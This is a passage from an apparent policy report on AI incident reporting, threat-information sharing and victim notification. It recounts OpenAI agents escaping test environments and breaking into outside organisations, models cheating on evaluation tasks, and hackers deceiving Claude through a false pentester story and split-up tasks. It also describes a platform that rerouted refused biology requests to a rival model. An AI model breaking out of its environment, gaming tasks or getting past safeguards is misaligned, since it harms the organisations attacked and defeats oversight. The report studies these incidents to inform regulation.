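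OpenAI voluntarily told the public about the breach, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, learned more by using his legal powers. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported by Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the others may have been minor, or the company may have counted differently in public. But if the figures are right, a regulator relying on OpenAI's public statements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

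Bonta did not need SB 53 to sue OpenAI, which he accuses of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that the suit seems to single it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). General laws like these can punish a company after an investigation, but they don't require the company to alert the state to a problem that may need investigating.

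### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events likely to change what the government or public thinks about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but would no longer be necessary. The rule would very probably cover the Hugging Face breach. It would also cover the intrusion campaign and the foiled biological attack, even though the models in those cases were doing what a user asked.

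They also want more detail in the reports. California would not have learned from a date and a short description how secure OpenAI's test environment was, what instructions the models had, or how long OpenAI took to notice the breach. They would also ask whether the company had seen similar incidents before. That question was useful because The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported a month later that a breakout by OpenAI's agents had gone on for months before the hack. They want regulators to be able to refine the reporting rules as they learn more, and to investigate when a company's first answers are inadequate.

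A fuller report about misuse might have to quote some of the user's prompts. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a company could not simply give those prompts to a state agency outside an emergency. Describing the method without quoting the user would probably avoid this problem, and would usually be enough to explain how a safeguard failed.

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, according to The Next Web, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident narrowly, as conduct by a model that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

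In September, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's position in more detail in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He wants developers to promptly notify affected organisations in writing when a model breaks into their systems during development or testing. He also supports federal reporting rules for other serious incidents, though OpenAI is still working out which incidents the rules should cover.

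OpenAI has an interest in how legislators write these rules. The Next Web noted that the company didn't support SB 53 until the governor had signed it. The outlet also cited Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, who suggested that asking for tougher rules lets OpenAI advertise how powerful its unreleased models are. But the rules it requested would also burden the company, because they would cover the incident that its own tests produced.

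The larger problem is that OpenAI's specific proposals deal with models that misbehave during development, not with customers who misuse them afterwards. They would cover the Hugging Face breach but none of the three attacks described above. It makes little difference to the victim whether a model broke in on its own initiative or because a hacker told it to. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since a model that acts against its developer's wishes may reveal a deeper fault in its training. But a model that helps a hacker has also got past safeguards meant to stop it, and a regulator would want to know how.

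*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. It says California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A reporting threshold that missed the Hugging Face breach is hard to reconcile with that need, because the state can't check a company's claims against evidence it never receives.

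On 18 November California published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent safety testing throughout a model's development and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Governor Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

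Changing the list of reportable incidents will probably take a new law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies have to report.

### The case for keeping the triggers narrow

A wide duty to report would take up companies' time. They would have to write more reports and investigate many more events to decide which ones qualified, perhaps while the same staff were still trying to contain an attack. This would be hardest for small developers. Lehane thinks federal safety requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable models. Legislators could do that and still require those laboratories to report more kinds of incident, so the burden on small companies is mainly a reason to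 limit which companies must report.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A useful report explains how a user defeated a safeguard, and another attacker could use that explanation. When the California Legislature exempted these reports from public records requests, it found that disclosing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. Companies might also write vaguer reports if they feared competitors would see them.

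Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules, but they also want officials to pass reports to the people who can use them, including federal agencies and, where appropriate, the public. These aims conflict to some extent, since every new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. But a report that stays in a state office with little expertise or authority may help nobody, and Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for limiting what officials can share about companies' internal use of their models.

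The strongest objection is that a broad reporting duty could make the important cases hard to find. Arnold and Llerena cite a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model took a screenshot of a fake version of an app instead of updating the real one. If every such deception were reportable, California's Office of Emergency Services could receive thousands of reports about models cheating on tests. A company with something serious to hide might welcome that volume of reports. *Trust but Verify* therefore treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices the state has to make.

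This is a good reason not to require a report whenever a model deceives someone, but a much weaker reason to exclude break-ins at outside organisations or serious attempts to make a biological weapon, which are presumably much rarer. Anthropic's review of its own test runs found that its models had broken into only three organisations. A state office could handle even the 80 or so incidents in the California complaint if each came with a page of explanation.

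A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company has to report only what its own risk assessments reveal, it can protect itself by making fewer or weaker assessments. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the most diligent companies don't look the most dangerous.

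They also suggest requiring a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed account for only the most serious. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing an attack, the company could send the brief notice first and the details once the danger had passed. Less urgent cases could go into a report every few months.

This would answer most of the objection about cost, and California's form is already short enough to serve as the notice. The company that helped uncover the foiled biological attack could send the state four short items without naming the user. Officials, who may not learn of the incident at all under the present law, could then decide whether they needed to know more.

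## The case for telling other AI companies and security defenders

When a developer bans an attacker, it protects only its own service. He can open an account the same day with a rival whose staff know nothing about him. Supporters of sharing therefore want the developer to warn the companies he may turn to next and the security teams that defend his likely targets. These recipients may be able to act within minutes, long before a regulator has read a report. Chris Butera, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, described the principle as "one organization's detection is another's protection" (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

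One developer's disclosure has already helped another. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. The announcement was public, and the intrusions came from models being tested rather than from customers. But the episode suggests that a company can have evidence of an attack for months without looking for it until another company describes something similar.

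### How security teams warn each other

People who defend computer networks have shared warnings for decades. If a bank's staff find a malicious program on an employee's computer, they can send other banks the file's hash, or digital fingerprint, and the network address the program was sending data to. The other banks can load these details, called indicators of compromise, into their security software, which searches for the file and blocks the address. The indicators reveal almost nothing about the first bank's customers.

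In the United States, these warnings often pass through an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, which serves the companies in one industry. Financial firms set up one of the first in 1999. An ISAC's analysts can check a report, remove the name of the member that sent it and pass it to the others. The federal government also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators directly from one computer to another. *Why Congress Must Protect Cyber Sharing*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts more than 200 participants outside the federal government and millions of indicators a year.

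Indicators go out of date quickly. An attacker can switch to a new network address in minutes, and a small change to a file gives it a new hash. Defenders therefore also describe the attacker's methods, often using a shared vocabulary called MITRE ATT&CK. Methods are harder to change but also harder to search for, because each company has to work out what a method would look like in its own records.

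Senders use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how widely a warning is shared. The protocol is a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it from the sender |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients if they need it |
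| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. A recipient who ignores them mainly risks being left out of future warnings. Strict labels also make warnings less useful, since a security chief who receives one marked red can't share it with the engineers who would search for the attacker.

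### The American law on sharing, and whether it is in force

Before 2015, company lawyers often advised against this kind of sharing because they feared lawsuits and antitrust claims, according to Lawfare, a legal website. Congress responded with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies give each other and the federal government "cyber threat indicators". These include attack methods, software flaws, network addresses and files. The Act applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it should override the limits in the Stored Communications Act for any item it covers.

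The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that a company following the Act's rules is protected from antitrust liability and from lawsuits over sharing information, and that the public cannot obtain that information through disclosure laws. Regulators can't use it against the company either, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, an inspector general found in 2023 that federal agencies were removing such information from what they shared. That is reassuring, although the agencies were presumably handling far more network addresses than conversations.

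The Act is in force as of 5 December 2026 but expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It has already lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate's would not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only if Congress also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

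The lapses are a rough test of how much the protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies exchange intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lack of a long-term renewal. That counts against business groups' warnings that defenders depend on the Act. But Daniel also thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations that had not yet started to share, which include many AI developers. In November, GAO reported that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

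Even when the Act was secure, companies used it less than Congress had hoped. The law firm Wiley's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* gives several reasons, including continuing fear of liability, a lack of information coming back from agencies, and an excess of low-value information. CSIS credits the Act with speeding up the response to the SolarWinds breach and to Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure, though it is hard to know how much of the sharing involved would have happened without the Act.

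A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), will require hospitals, power companies and other organisations covered by its final rule to tell the government about a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but this requirement has not yet taken effect. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there in late November. For now, as Mascellino notes, only civilian federal agencies have to report to CISA.

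CIRCIA would do little to get warnings to other AI companies and security defenders. It places the duty to report on the victim, and a power company that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't report it. An AI developer that saw the same intrusion in its logs wouldn't have to report it merely because the hacker was its customer. Reports also go only to the government, which decides whom to warn, while the 2015 Act lets companies warn each other directly.

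### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case of an AI developer catching hackers at work shows that a developer can learn a great deal about an attack while other defenders may receive little of that information. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It later concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about thirty organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

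The hackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. The model sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

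Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. In its full report, Anthropic said it had also notified industry partners, but did not name them or describe what it shared with them. So outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Google had a chance in September to look for the same hackers among their own users.

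The 2015 Act lapsed for six weeks between the discovery and the public report, and came back into force the day before Anthropic published. The timing is probably a coincidence, because the ten-day investigation fell before or around the start of the lapse, and a company doesn't need the Act's permission to publish a general description of an attack.

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, so a company that feared it was one of the thirty had nothing to search for. Security firms' reports on state-backed hackers usually end with pages of such indicators, including network addresses and file hashes. Without them, other researchers could not check Anthropic's claims about who was responsible or how much the model had done by itself.

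This is a fair criticism of what Anthropic published, though the company may have given indicators to the victims and the authorities privately. File hashes would also have been less useful than usual, because the hackers mostly used open-source tools that legitimate testers use too, so searching for them would have produced many false alarms. The addresses the hackers worked from or sent stolen files to would have been better evidence. Anthropic might have had a good reason to withhold these during an investigation, but that reason gets weaker with time.

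Other AI developers needed different information to look for similar customers: the hackers' false story about a security firm, their habit of splitting an attack into innocent-looking tasks, and the pace of their requests. Anthropic published all three, but it first gave the pace as thousands of requests per second, and an alarm set to that figure would have missed the attack. It later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

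### What AI developers share with each other

Some sharing between developers began earlier. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly reported that they had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft already tracked the groups through its security business, and OpenAI could see what they asked its models. The hackers had mostly used the models for research, translation and simple coding. Microsoft also promised that if it found an attacker using another company's AI, it would promptly notify that company and share the relevant data. This is close to what supporters of sharing want from every developer. But Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor at the time, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

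Rival AI companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in advanced models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement is well suited to sharing a new way to get round a safeguard, but less obviously suited to sharing information about a named customer who has threatened to shoot someone.

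There appears to be no public count of the warnings members have exchanged, or of the accounts they closed as a result. The Forum may have good reason to keep the contents of the warnings secret, but publishing totals would reveal little. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement has stopped an attack or is mostly a way to share research.

Companies already share information about individual users to protect children. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched a program for this, called Lantern, in November 2023. A company that finds an adult grooming children can upload a "signal", such as an email address, a username or a phrase that abusers use as code. The other companies check the signal, which is not supposed to be proof, against their own records and decide for themselves whether the user has broken their rules.

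In a pilot, the file storage service MEGA shared web addresses that it had linked to child abuse. Meta investigated them and removed more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts and pages. The pilot is the clearest evidence that one company's warning can expose offenders on another's service, but it doesn't show how many of the removals were mistakes or whether the offenders came back. Companies can also share information about child abuse more easily than about violent talk, because they already agree on what is forbidden and many abusers trade files that have digital fingerprints.

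The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), which would be the first such centre for a technology rather than an industry. It would probably help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nick Andersen, a federal cybersecurity official, told reporters that there was no timeline and that agencies were still considering several designs.

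In July 2026 the White House announced a narrower group, in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities they have found. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the group includes developers of open models. A hospital can use a list of flaws to decide what to repair, but not to learn that someone is attacking it. On 12 November a federal task force discussed standards under which developers would share cybersecurity information, and ways to encourage banks and energy companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

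The idea is popular with specialists outside government. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what AI security needs most. Respondents ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the report's authors work for Irregular, the company that ran the tests in which several developers' models broke into real systems. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center", named after the offices that combine intelligence from several agencies.

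Not all of these proposals address misuse by customers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes an AI-ISAC mainly to guard against foreign governments secretly tampering with models, for example by planting harmful text in their training data. A centre designed for that purpose would connect developers with intelligence agencies and might have no procedure for handling a warning about an ordinary user.

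### From file fingerprints to conversations

A malicious file is malicious on anyone's computer, and defenders can find copies by searching for its hash. But two people planning the same attack will use different words, so a rival that received a suspicious transcript could not search its own service for copies. It would have to look for the person, so the developer sharing the transcript would have to share personal data.

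What a developer knows about a case can be divided into parts, and some are much safer to share than others.

| What the developer shares | What the recipient can do | Risk to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and file hashes from an intrusion | Search records, block traffic | Low, unless innocent people use the same address |
| A description of how someone got past a safeguard | Test its own model, build a detector | Almost none if it leaves out the user's words |
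| Email address, phone number or payment details | Find and review the same person's account | High if the suspicion is wrong |
| The conversation | Judge the danger for itself | Highest, since it may be intimate and identify other people |

For a network intrusion, the first two rows would often be enough. Security teams' practice carries over best here, and it is hard to see a good privacy argument against it. After Tumbler Ridge, the second row would also have let other developers check their own chatbots for the same weakness.

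Legal protection follows a similar line, at least in the United States. The 2015 Act covers threats to computer systems and the information on them, so a hacker's commands may count as an indicator that the developer can share, even if he typed them into a chat. A plan to shoot people at a school would not count, and neither would most questions about growing a pathogen. Breaking a consumer service's terms is not, on its own, a cybersecurity threat under the Act. In those cases the Stored Communications Act would apply, and it may let the developer give a rival the name on an account but not the messages.

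The 2015 Act is less clear about tricks for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI companies need, but he would still like Congress to add some definitions. His example was distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. These attacks threaten the developer's business more than the public, and Congress could update the Act to cover them without doing anything about violent users.

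European law is stricter about the third and fourth rows. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, which helps justify sharing indicators. But it lets only official bodies process data about criminal offences, unless a specific law authorises the use. A private list of people whom AI companies suspect of planning crimes would probably need legislation.

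### Shared blocklists and people excluded by mistake

If developers do share identities, the simplest system is a common blocklist. Any member could add a user, and every other member would refuse to serve him. Bans would then apply as widely as supporters of sharing want. But a user banned by one reviewer's mistake would also lose access to most of the leading models, and a programmer could lose his job or a student her degree as a result.

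A successful appeal to OpenAI wouldn't automatically restore an account that Anthropic had closed based on OpenAI's report. The user might not know the two bans were connected. In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), legal scholar Evelyn Douek raised a similar problem with social media companies sharing lists of terrorist material. She argued that such cooperation can spread one company's errors and make it harder for outsiders to see who decided what.

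Lantern treats each signal as a reason to review an account and leaves the decision to the recipient. This protects users well when the recipient has its own evidence. But if the banned user has only just opened an account, there may be nothing to review. The recipient must then either wait for the user to do something or act on its rival's suspicion, and if it waited and an attack followed, it would find the delay very hard to explain. Recipients might also find an innocent conversation suspicious because they knew another company had flagged the user.

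British banks share records of suspected fraud through a body called Cifas, and a record can make it very hard to open an account anywhere for up to six years. The bank that files it must have evidence strong enough to support a report to the police. A customer can see the record, complain to the bank and then to Cifas, and take the case to an ombudsman if that fails. People still describe serious harm from mistaken records, so the right to appeal does not make a blocklist safe. But AI developers could at least adopt the same standard of evidence, tell users when a shared record contributed to a ban, and send corrections to everyone who received the original record.

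A shared blocklist might not catch the right people. OpenAI failed to recognise Van Rootselaar when she opened a second account, even though it had all the data from her first. A rival that received only an old email address would do worse. Passports or face scans would work better, but every customer would have to provide them. Network addresses are a poor substitute, because a university or a whole mobile network may share one.

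A state-backed group can easily buy new identities, so a blocklist would mostly stop people who are careless or acting alone. It would still be useful, since several of the attackers in this report took little trouble to hide. This supports sharing a short list of users who have made specific threats or carried out an attack, but not the names of everyone a developer has banned over violence.

Under American antitrust law, too, a programme in which each company receives a warning and makes its own decision is much easier to defend than an agreement to refuse service. Competitors who agree not to serve someone may be taking part in an illegal boycott. The 2015 Act would not protect them, because it covers the exchange of threat indicators but expressly does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists.

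### Free riding and rivalry

A developer that pays for good investigators gets little direct benefit from warning its rivals, who can use its findings without paying for investigators of their own. If enough companies do this, there will be fewer findings to share. This is a weakness of voluntary schemes, and the complaint in *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* about how little the government sends back is a version of it. Sharing groups can partly remedy this by making members contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, requires members to submit a minimum amount of intelligence. A minimum can encourage companies to submit poor intelligence, so somebody has to judge quality as well as quantity.

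Free riding seems a poor reason to stay silent about the gravest cases. Sending a warning takes very little effort once the investigation is over, and if it prevents an attack, it doesn't matter much that the recipient had done nothing to deserve it. A banned user may switch to a small developer that has few investigators.

Rivalry is a bigger obstacle. To warn a competitor properly, a company may have to admit that its model helped an attacker and explain which safeguard failed. The competitor could repeat this to customers, and the victims' lawyers could ask for the warning in court. The warning might also reveal how the company detects misuse. A dishonest company could exaggerate threats so that its rivals waste time or turn away good customers.

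A sharing centre could partly address this by removing the sender's name, as ISACs do for banks. This would work less well for AI companies because there are only a handful of leading developers, and a description of the model's behaviour may identify the company. Members would also need to promise not to use warnings in marketing. Banks compete fiercely but have shared intelligence for more than 25 years, partly because customers who lose money at one bank may lose trust in all of them. AI companies have a similar reason to share, since an attack involving one company's model is likely to bring new rules for every company.

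No agreement between companies can cover a model that runs on the attacker's own computer. He has no account to close, and the developer that released the model can't see what he asks. The best open models are only some months behind the leading ones, so a determined hacker banned by every company can still use one of those. Warnings to AI companies can delay him or leave him with a weaker tool. Warnings to security teams stay useful for longer, because the teams can block his network addresses and repair the flaws he used, whichever model he turns to next.

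## The case for telling targets, users and the public

A company whose network has been breached has a stronger claim to a warning than other defenders because it is the one losing data. The person whose account the attacker used may be innocent and needs a chance to say so. The public has an interest in knowing how often models help with attacks and how well developers catch them, which requires much less detail about any one case. These three audiences usually need different notices.

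### What a target can do with a warning

A developer's logs can reveal things the target might never find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media outlets in the spring of 2026. The hacktivist tampered with one victim's backups, so even if the victim had noticed the intrusion, restoring from them would have reinfected its systems. A Russian espionage group linked its own devices to people's WhatsApp accounts and suppressed the read receipts while it copied their conversations. Its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. Anyone warned could have disconnected the extra device in a minute.

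A warning can help the victim even if it comes too late to prevent the theft, as it often will. In one intrusion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, the attacker went from one stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Few human reviewers would have read the case by then. After a later warning, the victim could still change its passwords, look for accounts the attacker had created and prepare for the ransom demand.

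### Breach-notification law as a model

The law already requires many organisations to tell people when someone steals their data. California passed the first American breach-notification law in 2002, and every state now has one. The European Union's version is part of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who must give notice | The business that owns or licenses the data | The organisation that decides how to use the data |
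| Who must receive it | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | The data protection regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| Trigger | Someone acquires certain personal data without permission, usually unencrypted | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk |
| Deadline | 30 days after discovery, with some exceptions | 72 hours for the regulator; "without undue delay" for individuals |

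Breach-notification laws usually bind the organisation that held the data. If a hacker uses Claude to copy an airline's passenger records, the airline has to tell the passengers. Anthropic does not, because nobody broke into its systems and the records were never its own. Some of the records may be in Anthropic's logs, but only because the attacker put them there. A developer would have to give notice if someone stole its users' personal data.

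This works badly when the victim doesn't know about the breach. The airline can't fulfil its duty if it is unaware of the breach, and the developer, which does know, has no such duty. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered during tests had not noticed, and presumably some victims of human attackers don't notice either.

A trigger limited to personal data leaves another gap. The Russian group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. A law like California's would not require anyone to be notified of that theft, because the kit was not personal data, even though the manufacturer would badly want to know.

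California and the EU both require a contractor that holds data for another organisation to tell that organisation promptly about a breach. The organisation is then responsible for informing the individuals. Legislators could give AI developers a similar duty to tell the breached organisation, which knows whose records it held and how to reach them. In the EU, this notice would also start the victim's 72-hour deadline, which runs from when the victim becomes aware of the breach.

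A sensible trigger for the duty would be evidence that the attacker had got in or had a working password. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers in Anthropic's report targeted roughly fifty organisations but broke into far fewer. If developers sent a notice for every scan, security teams would soon ignore the notices. Even with the stricter trigger, developers would make mistakes, since some apparent attackers are testers the target has hired.

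### What developers do for targets now

Developers warn some victims but have made few promises to do so. Anthropic contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases, as it did after the 2025 espionage campaign. But Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, which sets out its usual process, says only that the company shares what it has learned "when relevant" with governments, threat intelligence partners and the public, and doesn't mention targets. OpenAI has notified dozens of outside parties about break-ins by its own models, and the law it wants would require such notices only for models in development or testing.

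Sometimes the best recipient is the maker of the flawed software. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google believed they had found the flaw with an AI model, though probably not one of Google's. It told the tool's maker, which could protect every user by fixing the flaw. Google also described a suspected Chinese group using AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, but did not say whether it had warned either.

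A single break-in can also have hundreds of victims. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider's systems and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The AI developer would normally tell the provider first and let it contact its customers. If the provider didn't reply, the developer would have good reason to contact them itself.

Warning individuals is harder. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that identified each victim and estimated how much more they could take from him. OpenAI blacked out these details before publishing an example. Its account does not mention contacting the men, although a warning might have saved some of them from the final payment.

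Victims might not have believed a warning from the AI company. Another group in the same report posed as lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to help people who had already lost money to fraud. An unexpected message from an AI company would look very similar. A warning from the victim's bank or the local police would be more convincing. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm also issued public alerts, which can reach victims nobody has identified.

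If someone threatens a particular person's life, the developer should usually warn that person through the police. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act may bar the developer from sending them the messages, but the authorities can warn them without handing over the chat. British police already give such warnings, and a 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn people when they learn of a credible and specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them. However, the developer may never find out whether anyone passed the warning on.

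### The user under suspicion

The user who wrote the messages has the weakest claim to advance notice but a fairly strong claim to a fair hearing. OpenAI lets people appeal bans. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes. If developers also published how many appeals succeed, outsiders could roughly estimate how many bans are mistaken, although many innocent people never appeal.

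An appeal is only useful if the user knows what she is accused of. A novelist who is told "You broke our rules on violence" can probably explain herself. Quoting the sentence that set off the classifier would help her more, but it would also help an attacker evade the classifier next time. A developer could name the rule and give the approximate date of the conversation, but leave out how it detected the problem.

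Users also have an interest in knowing when their data goes to the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 620 government requests for information other than chat content, in addition to requests for content. It doesn't say how many users it notified. When American police use a warrant to get messages from a provider, federal law doesn't require the police to notify the account holder, and a court can order the provider not to.

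A referral is different because the company starts it, so there may be no court order for the user to discover later. If officers read the messages and close the file without visiting the user, the user may never learn that the police have them. Telling the user afterwards would let them correct a mistake or ask the police to delete the record. This could wait until it no longer risked helping a suspect.

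### The innocent owner of a stolen account

Hackers increasingly use other people's accounts. Businesses connect to a model with an API key, a kind of password for software, and anyone who steals the key can run the model at the owner's expense. Anthropic points out that this also helps hide the thief, because the activity appears to be the owner's. The French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them to blend in with the owners' traffic. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

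Thieves can take over a company's wider cloud account in the same way. SecurityBrief, reporting on Google's research, describes an intruder who got in with an exposed access token, turned on the company's AI services and requested more computing power.

A developer that treats the owner as the attacker could cut off an innocent business or misdirect the police. The developer can suspend the key immediately, but it should normally ask the owner before doing anything hard to reverse. The owner needs the dates and network addresses involved, and an instruction to replace the key. The owner also needs to know that it has probably had a breach of its own, since the thief must have found the key somewhere, perhaps in an app that exposed it to the public or on a server full of customers' data.

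Some account owners have been careless or have tried to save money. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude but supplied a different model, and its software stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials. The buyers had probably broken Anthropic's rules by using an unauthorised reseller, but they should still be told that criminals have their logins.

### The business whose own user did the harm

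Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a tutoring app or a customer service bot. The model's developer sees the company's API key but may not know which user wrote a message. OpenAI and Anthropic both let companies attach a code for the individual user to each request. If a company does this, the developer can report the code to the company, which can then look up the user and close that account instead of losing access to the model for all its users.

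An honest business is therefore very useful to tell, because it may know the user's name and may know that the alarming questions came from a nurse on a poisons helpline. The developer should send it the code, the times and the type of problem, but need not send the conversation if the business has its own copy.

But the business may be part of the scheme. Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic's classifier had blocked a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The platform's developers saw such blocks as a nuisance to their customers and built a system that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Telling the developers which researcher had set off the classifier would only have helped them improve that system.

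Employers need separate treatment because they may be both the customer and the target. If a worker makes a threat on a company's ChatGPT account, warning the employer may allow it to keep him out of the building, but could also get him fired if he was only venting about his manager. The developer should have to meet roughly the same test for telling an employer about violent messages as for telling the police, since the consequences for an innocent worker can be almost as serious.

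### Parents and trusted contacts

In autumn 2025, after banning Van Rootselaar's first account, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include alerts to the parents of distressed teenagers. The alerts are rare and go out by email, text message or phone notification. The trusted contact feature is easier to defend than an alert to a relative the user never picked, because adult users choose the recipient in advance.

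Both features are mainly for users who may need support themselves. Parents could also help when a teenager talks about hurting others. They may know whether he means it, and they could lock up a gun, for example. But they could be in danger too. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. A parent who gets a short alert without the chats might confront the child with no idea what he had planned.

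OpenAI is right to keep most of a teenager's conversations from his parents. An alert about violence would still have to make clear that the danger was to other people, and include some advice about weapons and whom to call. The alert should not replace a referral when the case meets the threshold for one. Before alerting a trusted contact, reviewers should check that the user hasn't threatened that person.

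### What the public threat reports contain

The leading developers publish reports on misuse they have found, but they choose which cases to include and how much detail to give. Some reports cover dozens of operations, and others cover only one, such as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), about a supposed research institute that praised Russia.

| Report | What it discloses | What it leaves out |
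|---|---|---|
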